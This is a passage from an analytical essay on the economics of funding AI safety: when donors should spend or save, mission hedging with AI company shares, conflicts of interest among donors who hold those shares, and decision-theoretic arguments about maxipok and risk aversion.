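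The money available has also grown. Manifund expected donors to give $1.9 billion in 2026, nearly half the entire stock that Cook and Corlouer assumed. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a possible further $40 billion a year, which depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public. One of them, Anthropic, had done so by late November, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). Many of its employees hold shares that they intend to give away.

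In Cook and Corlouer's model, a nearer deadline or a larger budget usually raises the best spending rate. But the model treats all the money as one fund that grows at a steady rate, so it can't represent a donor whose investments might grow tenfold or more in a few years, or a sudden influx of money from other people.

### Saving for an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and their abilities rise very quickly. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 Forethought podcast episode, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discussed the case for keeping most philanthropic money until then. They thought a donor who took the prospect seriously should expect investments to grow, plausibly 10- to 100-fold. They also argued that money can still do good during the explosion,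 so AGI is not a deadline for spending it, and that AI workers would remove the staff shortages that make organisations slow to expand.

In the two-decade formula, higher returns raise G, and the lack of a deadline lowers q, the chance that saved money comes too late. How much these changes should affect the donor's decision depends on R. A lone funder with logarithmic utility should spend a share q × G/(G − 1) of its budget now, which is only slightly more than q when returns are high. A hundredfold return justifies saving almost everything only if q is tiny or the utility curve is nearly straight.

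In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply published by Manifund, Carol N (2026) reports that MacAskill's draft had a large donor giving about 5% of its philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and proposes 30–50% instead. For a lone logarithmic funder that expects a tenfold return, giving 5% fits a q of about 4.5% and giving 30–50% fits a q of 27–45%, but Carol N's main argument is about other donors.

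Carol N assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to its share of all giving. A donor with $1 billion could provide half of this year's giving. If it waits until its money has grown tenfold to $10 billion, the fortunes of AI company staff and investors will have grown tenfold too. Carol N estimates that their future giving would be $100 billion a year at their current wealth, so it would be $1 trillion a year after that growth.

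For small gifts, treating impact as proportional to a donor's share of total giving is equivalent to assuming logarithmic utility. On these figures, total giving rises 500-fold, from $2 billion to $1 trillion a year, while a saved dollar grows to $10. If the value of an extra dollar is proportional to total giving raised to the power −R, waiting is better when 10 × 500^(−R) is above 1, which means R must be below 0.37. With the R of 0.7 implied by Cook and Corlouer's exponent for research, a dollar given now does about eight times as much good as a dollar saved. Starting from Stan's $40 billion a year instead of $100 billion raises the break-even R only to 0.43.

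The argument also requires each year to have its own curve. If only total spending before the outcome counted, as in Dickens's model, a large amount of later money would lower the value of giving now and giving later equally, and the saved dollar would still count ten times. Scarcity makes early giving more valuable only if early money buys things that later money can't, such as an extra year of a researcher's training.

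How much the influx of new money matters will vary between projects. A commenter on *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* expected new donors to support research into how AI models work internally, but not campaigns to pause AI development. Someone who favours such campaigns therefore has less reason to give before the new money arrives. In *We need unhobbled donors*, a writer who works in AI safety communications and policy expects the money to arrive slowly and unevenly, and urges individual donors to fund neglected projects before it does.

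If funders can hire AI workers later, their utility curve should be straighter then than it is now. At present, a large grant soon runs into a shortage of good people. Forethought's earlier note points out that once an AI system can do a job, a funder could employ as many equally skilled copies as it could pay for. The note concludes that people who can work on reducing the risk of AI takeover now probably have the most influence if AGI comes soon, while funders have more if it comes somewhat later.

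Carol N answered that organisations need calendar time to find out what to do and to earn trust, and that donors learn from the results of early grants. If so, spending now raises the later curve, and its value is understated by the two-decade formula, in which an early dollar adds no more than a dollar's worth of later success. MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks the best use of money today is often to help donors give more effectively later, and that existing opportunities might justify hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He also worries that learning to give well at scale may require a series of real-world trials that no amount of AI labour can shorten, in which case his whole argument might fail.

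The evidence on this point favours giving some money early. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that Washington's few AI safety advocacy groups can't absorb the coming money, and that spending too much of it too narrowly would provoke a backlash. The curve would then slope downward, and only earlier spending on a wider range of groups could improve the slope. Coefficient Giving is already paying for new capacity in technical research. Its Project Tailwind, which Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* announced in September 2026, offers founders up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale. However, none of this evidence supports a particular percentage. Manifund also has an interest in early giving, since one of the uses Carol N suggests for $100 million is Manifund's own regranting programme.

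The tenfold return is also uncertain. A reader of Manifund's newsletter objected that if such returns were easy to predict, more investors would already have bought the shares. MacAskill and Davidson believe the market has not priced in an intelligence explosion. If they are wrong, G is smaller, and a funder with a low R should save much less.

Carol N also disputes that money will still be useful later. A donor who waits until AI systems are more capable and then gives them hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment may be handing control to the systems the donor was worried about. MacAskill and Moorhouse had themselves argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that people can't always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems and should start preparing now.

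Even within an explosion, early work may be worth more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among safety research, research that makes its AI more capable, and its customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage. In the main version of the model, a company that takes computing power from customers for safety should take more near the start. Doing so cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. The size of these reductions depends on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, but the reason for starting early applies whenever knowledge lasts and the danger is spread over time.

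Part of the disagreement is about what donors are trying to achieve. A commenter on *Contra MacAskill* pointed out that MacAskill expects futures without extinction to differ enormously in value, so he considers improving them more important than making survival more likely. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) therefore discusses how donors might spend money after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. For a donor with that aim, q is low because much of the important spending comes after the danger of extinction has passed. A donor who cares only about preventing extinction has no use for money left over after the danger has passed, and should save only while it expects to spend the larger sum in time to help prevent extinction.

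## Holding assets that rise with the danger

Two portfolios can have the same average return and the same risk, even though one pays off when the problem gets worse and the other when it gets easier. If a dollar does more good in one of those situations, a funder that is saving its money should care which portfolio it holds.

In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), Federal Reserve Board economist Brigitte Roth Tran studied this choice for foundations that can buy shares in companies whose activities they oppose. Some foundations refuse to hold such shares. Others invest for the highest return and keep their investments separate from their charitable work. Roth Tran proposed that some foundations should buy more of these shares than an ordinary investor would, a strategy she called mission hedging.

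The American Economic Association's article *Mission insurance* (2019), which draws on an interview with her, gives the example of a foundation that wants to end tobacco use and owns tobacco shares. If a tobacco company gets legislators to weaken the advertising laws, its shares rise and the foundation has more money to fight back. If the company goes out of business, the foundation loses its investment but no longer needs the money.

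### Roth Tran's result

Let M be the marginal value of money to the foundation when it comes to spend its endowment, and suppose it moves a dollar from asset k to asset j. Its expected utility changes by

E[M] × E[rⱼ − rₖ] + Cov(M, rⱼ − rₖ),

where rⱼ and rₖ are the two returns. The first term is the difference in average return that any investor would consider. The second is a covariance, which is positive if asset j tends to do better than asset k when money is unusually valuable to the foundation.

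Roth Tran then splits the covariance into a part that comes from the whole stock market and a part specific to each company. A foundation that trains unemployed people needs more money in recessions, so it should avoid shares that rise and fall sharply with the market. A foundation that protects open land from developers may want such shares, because building speeds up in a boom. Ordinary investors try to diversify away company-specific risk, but in the published version, Roth Tran (2019) argues that a foundation may want to keep some of it if the company's fortunes depend on the activity the foundation opposes.

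All this requires M to rise when the problem gets worse, and Roth Tran gives two reasons why it might. The damage may accelerate, as when a species loses the last of its habitat, or the foundation's work may remove a fixed proportion of the problem. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades 1% of smokers to quit does twice as much good if there are twice as many smokers. The strategy suits only foundations with a narrow mission. A university with shares in oil companies, for example, has no special need for money when the climate gets worse.

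Hauke Hillebrandt's *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* extends the idea to other causes, including AI, and illustrates it with a climate foundation that has $1 million. In the example, warming is equally likely to be mild or severe. The foundation can hold a diversified portfolio or fossil-fuel shares, and it spends the year's profit on climate projects. The table gives the projects' benefit in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health.

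| | Mild warming | Severe warming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs per $1,000 spent | 10 | 100 | |
| Profit from diversified portfolio | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Profit from fossil-fuel shares | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| QALYs from diversified portfolio | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |
| QALYs from fossil-fuel shares | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |

If a dollar does ten times as much good under severe warming as under mild warming, the fossil-fuel shares do 11% more good despite earning 30% less on average. The foundation gives up $40,000 in the mild case to gain $10,000 in the severe one, so the shares do more good only if a dollar does more than four times as much good when warming is severe.

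Readers doubted that the assets' returns and the value of the foundation's money would both reliably rise with the danger. One pointed out that oil production and the oil price rise together when demand grows but move in opposite directions when supply changes, so higher emissions need not enrich the owners of oil assets. Another thought visible damage might attract other funders, making the foundation's own money less important just when it had more of it. Hillebrandt himself expected the value of climate spending might rise at first and then fall, once it was too late to do much.

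### Hedging and leveraging

*Mission correlation, more than just hedging* explains that a funder should generally aim to have more money in the worlds where giving is more cost-effective. If the marginal value of money is higher in worse worlds, the funder should hedge by holding assets that rise with the danger. If it is lower, the funder should hold assets that rise when the problem gets easier, which is called mission leveraging.

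*When to diversify?* (2022) compares this benefit with an ordinary return by multiplying the asset's volatility, the volatility of the good a dollar can do, and the correlation between the two. If an AI fund has a volatility of 25%, the value of a dollar of safety spending has a volatility of 15%, and the correlation is 0.3, the product is about 1.1% a year. A donor should be willing to accept a return about one percentage point lower from the fund than from an equally risky asset with no such correlation. If the correlation is negative, the asset must earn more to be worth holding.

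### What a binary payoff implies

In an earlier example, prevention cost $4 billion or $16 billion and the funder's portfolio ended at $5 billion or $20 billion. The funder always succeeded if its portfolio ended high when the cost was high, and succeeded half the time if its portfolio ended high when the cost was low. If the portfolio is half as large, it ends at $2.5 billion or $10 billion. The funder then always fails if its portfolio ends high when the cost is high, because $10 billion doesn't cover $16 billion and $2.5 billion doesn't cover $4 billion. It still succeeds half the time if its portfolio ends high when the cost is low. The richer funder should therefore hedge and the poorer one should leverage, though both face the same danger.

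The same thing happens with a smooth success curve. The marginal value of money is the density f(w) of the unknown cost T. If T is lognormal with median m and log standard deviation σ, the only part of ln f(w) that depends on m is −(ln w − ln m)²/(2σ²). Its slope with respect to ln m is

ln(w/m)/σ² = R(w) − 1,

where R is relative risk aversion. If the median cost rises by 1%, the marginal value of money changes by about (R − 1)%. It rises only if w is greater than m, which is to say only if success is more likely than not.

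If every possible cost rises by 1%, each dollar buys about 1% less of the work, but further work becomes about R% more valuable because the whole budget also buys less. The value of a dollar therefore changes by about (R − 1)%, whatever the distribution of T. A funder with a log-uniform belief about the cost has an R of 1 and no reason to hedge or leverage, while one with a Pareto belief has an R above 1 and should always hedge.

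A worse world could also have less time, so donors would spend less before the outcome is settled. The table applies both kinds of bad news to the running example.

| Total spending | Chance of success | Change in marginal value if the median cost doubles | Change in marginal value if total spending halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 6% | −56% | −12% |
| $10 billion | 50% | −10% | +80% |
| $100 billion | 94% | +83% | +265% |

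With a budget of $10 billion, a very small rise in the cost would make no difference, but a doubling would leave the budget well below the new median cost. Lost time is a better reason to hedge than a higher cost, because it applies whenever money has diminishing returns. The funder must still be able to sell the asset and spend the proceeds in the time left.

These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from data, and they hold only for small positions, because the values of a dollar in the two worlds converge as the funder moves money from one to the other. Suppose the median is equally likely to be $10 billion or $20 billion, and the funder can bet at fair odds on which is correct. A funder with $100 billion should hedge, but the best bet is only about $16 billion, and it raises the average chance of success from 89.8% to 90.1%. A funder with $1 billion should leverage, since betting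 half its money on the easier world raises its chance from 4.3% to 5.5%, while betting the same amount on the harder world lowers it to about 3%.

Michael Dickens suspected something like this in 2022, when he remarked that his binary model might favour leveraging. Faster AI progress makes researchers less likely to finish in time, so it might make additional research less valuable. The derivation supports him for a field that will probably fail. Against the model, he had set the common belief that safety research matters more when there is less of it. In the running example, that belief is correct whenever total spending is above about $1 billion. But it is about how much research is done, and an increase in how much is required can still lower the value of money.

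Other bad news changes the marginal value of money by the same factor at every budget. Let h be the probability that the danger is real, meaning that it would cause a catastrophe without enough prevention. The marginal value of money is h × U'(w), so it doubles if h doubles. If the bad news is that the problem may be impossible to solve, the marginal value falls. A jump in the price of AI shares might reflect any of these kinds of news, so a funder can't decide whether to hedge just by predicting that the shares will rise as AI becomes more dangerous.

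### Dickens's estimates

Dickens built a general model of mission hedging before applying it to AI. He wanted a utility function with a constant R and a ceiling, because nobody can do more than eliminate the whole problem. If b is the size of the problem and R is 2, his function is −b/w, apart from a constant. Utility rises toward a ceiling of zero as money increases. For any R, the marginal value of money is b × w^(−R), so doubling the size of the problem doubles the value of each extra dollar.

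The investor can buy an ordinary diversified portfolio or a hedge that is uncorrelated with it. The best share of wealth to put in the hedge is

ρσ_b/(Rσ_h),

where ρ is the correlation between the hedge and the problem, σ_b is the volatility of the problem and σ_h is the volatility of the hedge. Dickens gave the ordinary portfolio a return of 8% and the hedge a return of zero, both with a volatility of 18%. If ρ is 0.5, σ_b is 20% and R is 1.5, the investor should put 37% of their wealth in the hedge and 165% in the ordinary portfolio, borrowing the difference. The hedge is then 18% of everything the investor holds.

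Dickens tried correlations from 0.25 to 0.9. He varied the problem's volatility from 3%, his estimate for carbon emissions, to 20%, a high figure for AI progress. The hedge made up between 1.7% and 29% of the portfolio. R doesn't affect this fraction, because greater caution shrinks both holdings in the same proportion. The hedge added only 0.01% to 0.3% to expected utility.

With a binary payoff, if AI progress raises the cost of success in proportion, the marginal value of money varies with b^(R − 1) instead of b, and the best hedge is R − 1 times the one Dickens's formula recommends. An investor with an R of 1.5 should hold half that hedge, one with an R of 1 should hold none, and one with an R below 1 should bet against it. Dickens's study of AI gives R as 1.5 in its list of assumptions but as 2 in the appendix that justifies them. If R is 2, a binary payoff would leave the hedge unchanged.

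Dickens needed to know how much the pace of AI progress varies, and he tried three indirect measures. The revenue of American industries had a volatility of 18–20% a year, and scores on machine-learning tests had a volatility of about 15%. Metaculus forecasts of the date of AGI gave 4–9%, though he had to convert dates into rates of progress by a method he called questionable.

He also estimated how closely a portfolio could follow AI progress. Across industries, the average correlation between revenue and share returns was only 0.21, and it fell to 0.04 after he removed market-wide movements. An index of semiconductor companies had a correlation of 0.17 with test scores, barely higher than the 0.15 for the American stock market. He thought a carefully chosen portfolio might reach 0.4 and treated 0.5 as an upper limit.

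Most donors already have investments, so Dickens asked where they should put the next dollar. He assumed that they held half their money in a diversified portfolio and half in a few large positions they wanted to sell. Hedging was better than a global portfolio of shares and bonds when AI progress had a volatility of 20% and the hedge had a correlation of at least 0.25. The correlation had to be at least 0.3 with a volatility of 15%, and at least 0.5 with a volatility of 10%. Below 10%, no plausible correlation was high enough. Even on optimistic assumptions, hedging was worse than a more sophisticated portfolio that he expected to earn more than the global one.

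Dickens's main reason was leverage. He calculated that a global portfolio with enough borrowing to reach a volatility of 30% would return 12% a year. A hedge with the same volatility would return about 8% on his assumptions, and would have to make up the difference by paying off when money mattered more. He concluded from his general model that investors who can't borrow usually shouldn't hedge, but from his later study of AI that they probably should. The conclusions differ because he assumed that the hedge had no return of its own in the general model, but returned 7% a year in the later study, compared with 5% for a global portfolio without borrowing.

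Dickens also tried a version in which wealth grows until AGI arrives and is then spent on a chance of solving alignment. A hedge does best in the worlds where money has the least time to grow. He found no reasonable inputs for which the next dollar should go into the hedge. One set of inputs that did favour hedging required an asset with 300% volatility.

Dickens put a 70% probability on the claim that donors to AI safety should not mission-hedge with their next dollar. He put only 60% on the claim that they should not hold extra AI shares for any reason, because a donor who thinks the market underestimates AI could buy them simply for profit. Under assumptions unfavourable to hedging, AI shares would have to beat the market by only one percentage point a year to look better than the global portfolio, but by ten points to look better than the more sophisticated one.

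His data end in 2021, before the boom in AI shares. The companies doing the most AI research then were giants such as Google that profited mainly from other products, and he found only about a dozen funds that specialised in AI. Some donors now own large stakes in companies that do little besides AI. Such shares may follow AI progress more closely than any index he tested, which would strengthen the case for hedging. But the formula describes how the whole community's money should be invested, and much of that money is already in AI.

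### Donors who already own AI companies

*Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reported the founders' pledge in January 2026. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes similar plans among the company's staff. The older money behind Coefficient Giving also came from a technology fortune, but that fortune began as Facebook shares and is much less dependent on AI.

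Nobody has published a full account of these holdings. One writer who looked into them in 2026 thought that most of the money set aside for such causes was in Anthropic shares, and that anyone allocating it from scratch would put only a small fraction there. A reader guessed that the founders own about 10% of the company and will spend 17% of their stake on good AI safety work. If so, each $100 billion of Anthropic's value would provide $1.7 billion for the field from the founders alone, almost as much as Manifund expected all donors to give in 2026.

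This exposure can reverse the case for hedging. Suppose R is 2 and faster AI progress would double the cost of success. Each dollar would then be worth twice as much in the fast world if donors' total wealth stayed the same. But if their AI shares tripled that wealth, the dollar's value would be divided by nine, leaving it at 22% of its value in the slow world. A small donor should then hold assets that do well when AI progress is slow. On these assumptions, buying AI shares as a hedge makes sense only if the fast world would increase total donor wealth by less than 41%. With an R of 1.5, the limit is 26%.

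A donor who buys the same shares as other donors also takes on the risks of one company. Suppose other donors hold 30% of their money in a company whose shares have a volatility of 40%, and R is 1. If the shares rise by 10%, the total pot grows by 3% and each dollar becomes about 3% less valuable. By the measure in *When to diversify?*, owning the shares costs a small donor 4.8% a year compared with an equally risky asset unrelated to the pot. The post, written after the collapse of FTX, advises most donors to make their investments as independent of the community's total portfolio as they reasonably can.

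Which AI company's shares donors hold also matters. A reader who discussed selling Anthropic shares pointed out that if Anthropic is the most responsible developer, donations are less important in a world where it wins. Holding its shares would then be leveraging, and holding shares in a more reckless rival would be hedging. The writer who examined donors' holdings thought that Anthropic's success had an unclear effect on the value of safety spending, and that the share price was an imperfect guide to who was leading.

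Share prices can also fall without making AI any safer. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, lost about 60% of its value in 2022. A crash might slow AI development by making it harder for companies to raise money, and safety donors would then lose money when they needed less. But slow adoption of AI products by businesses could also cause a crash while research continued at the same pace. Donors would then have less money and face nearly as much danger.

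Some donors may prefer to bet on a crash in AI shares. In a discussion of what such a crash would mean for AI safety, one reader suggested that people who are very pessimistic about alignment should hold assets that rise when AI shares fall. They would then have the most money in worlds where AI develops more slowly and they still have a chance. Under the binary model, this is the best strategy for a field whose spending is far below the median cost.

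Donors with one large holding have a reason to sell some of it, whatever their view of hedging. *Most donors get risk wrong*, written by an adviser, finds that many donors keep the money they plan to give away at close to maximum risk, often in a single company, and then fund only the organisations with the most evidence behind them. For a large donor on the concave part of the success curve, taking that much investment risk is a mistake even if the shares are a good hedge, because a small holding would provide most of the benefit.

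### Does the investment make things worse?

Mission hedging assumes that buying a company's shares doesn't help the company. When an investor buys existing shares, the money goes to the previous owner, but a large purchase could still raise the share price and make it cheaper for the company to raise money. Roth Tran reviews the evidence and finds that share purchases usually have little effect on what companies do. One model she cites implies that green investors would have to own about a fifth of polluting companies' shares before those companies changed their technology. The movement to boycott companies in apartheid South Africa was far larger than any one foundation's portfolio, yet studies disagree about its effect on share prices.

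*When to diversify?* cites an estimate that a dollar invested in the average listed American company makes the company about three cents larger, and suggests that the effect is smaller for the biggest companies. These figures don't apply to an investor who supplies new capital. Hillebrandt warned that hedging can backfire outside efficient markets, for instance when someone provides the first funding for a harmful start-up that would otherwise not exist. A donor who buys new shares directly from an AI developer may be funding the same research that their grants are meant to make safe.

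For people who already own the shares, the stronger objection is the conflict of interest. One critic argued that donors who invest in AI would be reluctant to support a pause in AI development that could wipe out their holdings, and compared them to climate donors who invest in oil. Another reader suggested keeping the shares in a charitable fund, where the donor could not profit from them personally. The critic replied that people also want to be able to give away a billion dollars, so the shares would still bias them.

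*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* applies the objection to a whole movement. Effective altruists made AI safety a priority, some of them joined AI companies and became rich, and their money now supports organisations that evaluate and oversee those companies. An organisation that depends on the value of one company's shares has a reason to avoid damaging that company, even if its donors act in good faith and never ask it to.

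The writer who had warned about a crash kept about half of his own share portfolio in AI companies. He estimated that if AI transformed the economy, AI shares would do at least ten times as well as the general index, and he doubted that conflicts of interest could make the money only a tenth as useful, but he was still uneasy about holding them. His comparison overstates the case for the shares when donors as a group are rich, because on the flat part of the success curve ten times as much money does much less than ten times as much good. A bias that weakens the organisations overseeing AI companies would also make everyone else's grants less valuable, and none of the hedging models includes that effect.

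## When the future has more than two values

A world that avoids catastrophe may still turn out only moderately well. Suppose catastrophe is worth 0, mediocre survival 0.3 and an excellent future 1, and a funder can afford one of two plans. Prevention lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 16% and leaves the ratio of mediocre to excellent futures unchanged. Reform, which might mean better institutions for governing a powerful technology, leaves the chance of catastrophe at 20% but makes some mediocre futures excellent.

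| | Catastrophe | Mediocre | Excellent | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.380 |
| Prevention | 16% | 63% | 21% | 0.399 |
| Reform | 20% | 56% | 24% | 0.408 |

Prevention gives a higher probability of survival than reform but a lower expected value. Prevention would have the higher expected value if mediocre survival were worth more than about 0.43.

The disagreement arises only because reform changes the relative odds of the surviving futures. If every option left those odds the same, expected value would be the chance of survival multiplied by a constant, and the funder could rank options by their chance of survival alone, however many grades of survival there were. A funder can probably treat the payoff as binary when choosing between two vaccines, but cannot when choosing between a vaccine and a constitution.

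### The case for two values

Bostrom's maxipok, which he offered as a rule of thumb, ranks plans only by their chance of avoiding catastrophe. He wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) call this condition Dichotomy. It holds when the value of the future is almost certain to lie in one of two narrow clusters, whatever we do. If we can also shift probability between the clusters, and movements within a cluster matter little, the best action overall will be close to the most effective one at preventing catastrophe.

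Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a stable global tyranny, even if nobody dies. A funder who counts only extinction as failure is therefore not following maxipok. If mediocre survival were worth 0.02 instead of 0.3, it would count as a catastrophe, and even a funder following maxipok would favour reform.

MacAskill and Assadi divide the benefit of an action into two parts. Write P for the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K for the average value of the future if we avoid it, with subscripts x for the action and b for doing nothing useful. With catastrophe at zero, the gain in expected value is

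(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The first term is the action's existential impact and the second is its trajectory impact. In the example, K is 0.475 without spending, so prevention gains 0.04 × 0.475 = 0.019, which is all existential impact. Reform raises K by 0.035 to 0.51 and gains 0.8 × 0.035 = 0.028, which is all trajectory impact.

Bostrom expected two clusters because he thought many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. A society that achieves 1% of what is possible might later achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator, for example, might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it to keep their present desires.

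A more economic version of the argument is that if people get diminishing utility from spending on themselves and roughly linear utility from spending on moral goals, the very rich will eventually devote almost every extra dollar to moral goals. But the goals with linear returns may be the wrong ones, since someone might want an endless supply of galaxies or of temples to a favourite god.

Another defence of Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit. If a restored Earth had a hundred billion people at any time, nearly all very happy and free, few of us would accept a 99.9% chance of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better. This suggests that such a world is already near the limit. But the argument works only if the limit is low. If value is the hyperbolic tangent of total wellbeing, a curve that levels off at 1, a world with 2 units of wellbeing has 96% of the maximum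 value, but one with 0.2 units has only 20%.

The best uses of resources may also be so much better than the rest that a future without them is worth almost nothing. Values would again fall into two clusters, unless different groups end up controlling different shares of the resources. If one group puts a tenth of everything to the best use, the future is worth about a tenth of the maximum. Moral uncertainty also produces values between the clusters. If a funder thinks mediocre survival is equally likely to be worth 0.05 or 0.95, its expected value is 0.5, even though each moral view is nearly two-valued.

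### Improving the futures we survive into

Following Maxipok can do harm if these objections are right. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a strong world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction but permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%. Maxipok implies that this government should be created, even though creating it would lower expected value from 99% to 95% of what a safe and free world would be worth.

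The example assumes that the 5% loss lasts. A defender of maxipok might object that the effects of anything short of an existential catastrophe fade over the centuries. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the same paper, argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century. Decisions about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other planets might be locked in too. A funder could try to delay such decisions, for instance by supporting treaties that expire unless governments renew them, or try to improve how people make them.

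The argument extends Forethought's work from the previous year. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025) suggested that a surviving civilisation would probably achieve only a small fraction of what it could. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argued that even an abundant future could be a moral catastrophe, because the best futures are a narrow target.

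If so, improving the future could add more value than securing it. In the three-outcome example, making survival certain would raise expected value from 0.38 to 0.475, and making every surviving future excellent would raise it to 0.8. But this doesn't show that money can achieve such improvements. A funder of reform must know which changes are improvements and have reason to think they will last, while a funder trying to prevent catastrophe needs much less agreement about what a good future contains.

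Expected value is P × K, so raising either factor is worth more when the other is higher. The funder should compare the proportion by which another dollar raises each. When P, the chance of survival, is 80%, one more percentage point is a proportional gain of 1.25%. Raising K from 0.475 to 0.485 is a gain of 2.1%.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggested that maxipok could be a valuable heuristic even if its strong form is false. This seems right for most funders of prevention. The objections to Dichotomy are persuasive, but they weaken the case for maxipok mainly when a project would noticeably change what kind of civilisation survives.

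### A sum of success curves

Grading the outcomes also changes the funder's utility of money. Let T₁ be the total spending needed to avoid catastrophe and T₂ the larger total needed for an excellent future. Covering the first cost adds 0.3 and covering the second adds another 0.7, so

U(w) = 0.3 × P(T₁ ≤ w) + 0.7 × P(T₂ ≤ w).

Each further grade adds a term equal to the increase in value over the grade below, multiplied by the chance that spending is enough to reach the new grade. Uncertainty about costs still turns each step into a curve, and the utility of money is the sum of these curves, weighted by the increases in value.

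In the table, T₁ has the running example's distribution, with a median of $10 billion, and T₂ is ten times as large.

| Total spending | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Chance of an excellent future | U(w) | R if only survival counts | R with three outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 6% | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| $10 billion | 50% | 6% | 0.19 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| $100 billion | 94% | 50% | 0.63 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
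| $1 trillion | 99.9% | 94% | 0.96 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The last column averages the two curves' values of R, weighting each by its curve's share of the value of the next dollar. At $100 billion, 88% of that value comes from the chance of an excellent future, and that curve's R is only 1.0. A rich field that can still use money to improve the future beyond survival should therefore take more investment risk than its survival curve suggests.

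Several earlier results still apply because they hold for any smooth U. A small donor's R is the whole pot's R multiplied by the donor's share, if the other donors' money is fixed. If every cost rises by 1%, the value of a dollar changes by about (R − 1)%, so the hedging rule is the same with the new R. If bad news raises only the cost of survival, the funder has to work out the effect on each curve separately.

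The advice to refuse every gamble once the budget covers the cost of survival no longer holds when surviving futures differ in value. Suppose catastrophe is worth 0, bare survival costs $5 billion and is worth 0.3, and an excellent future costs $10 billion and is worth 1. A funder with $5 billion can secure survival or take a fair double-or-nothing bet, which is worth 0.5 on average. A funder who maximises expected value takes the bet, but maxipok rules it out because it halves the chance of survival.

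The funder's attitude to risk now matters as well. With two outcomes, Buchak's risk function r never changed the ranking. With three, her formula gives

0.3 × r(P(survival)) + 0.7 × r(P(excellent future)).

If r squares each probability, the bet scores 0.25, so the certain 0.3 is better. Two funders with the same values and the same beliefs about costs can therefore disagree about whether to gamble.

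### Pettigrew's long miserable future

Caution has a more troubling effect when one of the futures in which humanity survives is worse than extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) addresses longtermists, who hold that the most urgent priorities concern the far future. He compares doing nothing with giving to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction in the next century by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The chances of the other outcomes rise or fall in proportion.

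The unit of utility is one year of extraordinarily happy human life. The best and worst futures both contain ten billion people for a billion years. The last column gives each outcome's weight in Buchak's theory when r(p) = p^1.5. Someone with this r values a coin toss between 100 units and nothing at about 35 units.

| Outcome | Utility | Probability | Weight for the cautious chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
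| Long miserable future | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Mediocre or shorter happy future | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Long happy future | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so by expected utility the Happy Future Fund does about a billion units of good. The cautious chooser gives the miserable future nearly five times the weight of the happy one. With those weights, a donation to the fund gains about 5 million units from the happy future and 1.5 million from the mediocre one, but loses 15 million from the miserable one. The Quiet End Foundation has the opposite effects, so it ranks first.

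The result depends on including the miserable future. Without it, extinction would be the worst outcome, and the Happy Future Fund would only move probability from extinction to better outcomes, so it would rank higher under every risk function. The result also requires a large enough exponent in r. With these numbers, the ranking reverses at an exponent of about 1.41.

Pettigrew's argument has four premises. First, the morally correct choice is the one that the correct decision theory requires, given some of the chooser's own attitudes and some set by morality. Second, the correct theory is Buchak's. Third, the probabilities and the attitude to risk should be the chooser's, if they are reasonable, and the utilities should be those set by morality. Fourth, on our present evidence, a moderately risk-averse person who follows this procedure will favour the Quiet End Foundation.

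A second version replaces the chooser's attitude to risk with a combination of the attitudes of everyone the choice might affect, giving extra weight to the cautious. Pettigrew compares this to leading eight roped climbers who agree about the value of the summit and the harm of a fall. If five would go on and three would turn back, he thinks the leader should turn back. Since most people are risk-averse, he concludes that on this version even a risk-tolerant donor may have to favour extinction. He doesn't endorse favouring extinction, and expects many readers to reject the longtermist's account of value or ethics instead.

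A risk-neutral utilitarian can reject the second premise, or deny that other people's caution should affect a choice about total wellbeing. Another reply is that the happy future contains goods, such as art and knowledge, with no equally bad counterpart in the miserable one. Pettigrew accepts that these goods could reverse the result for an exponent of 1.5 if they made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. With an exponent of 1.6, even multiplying its value by eight would not reverse the result.

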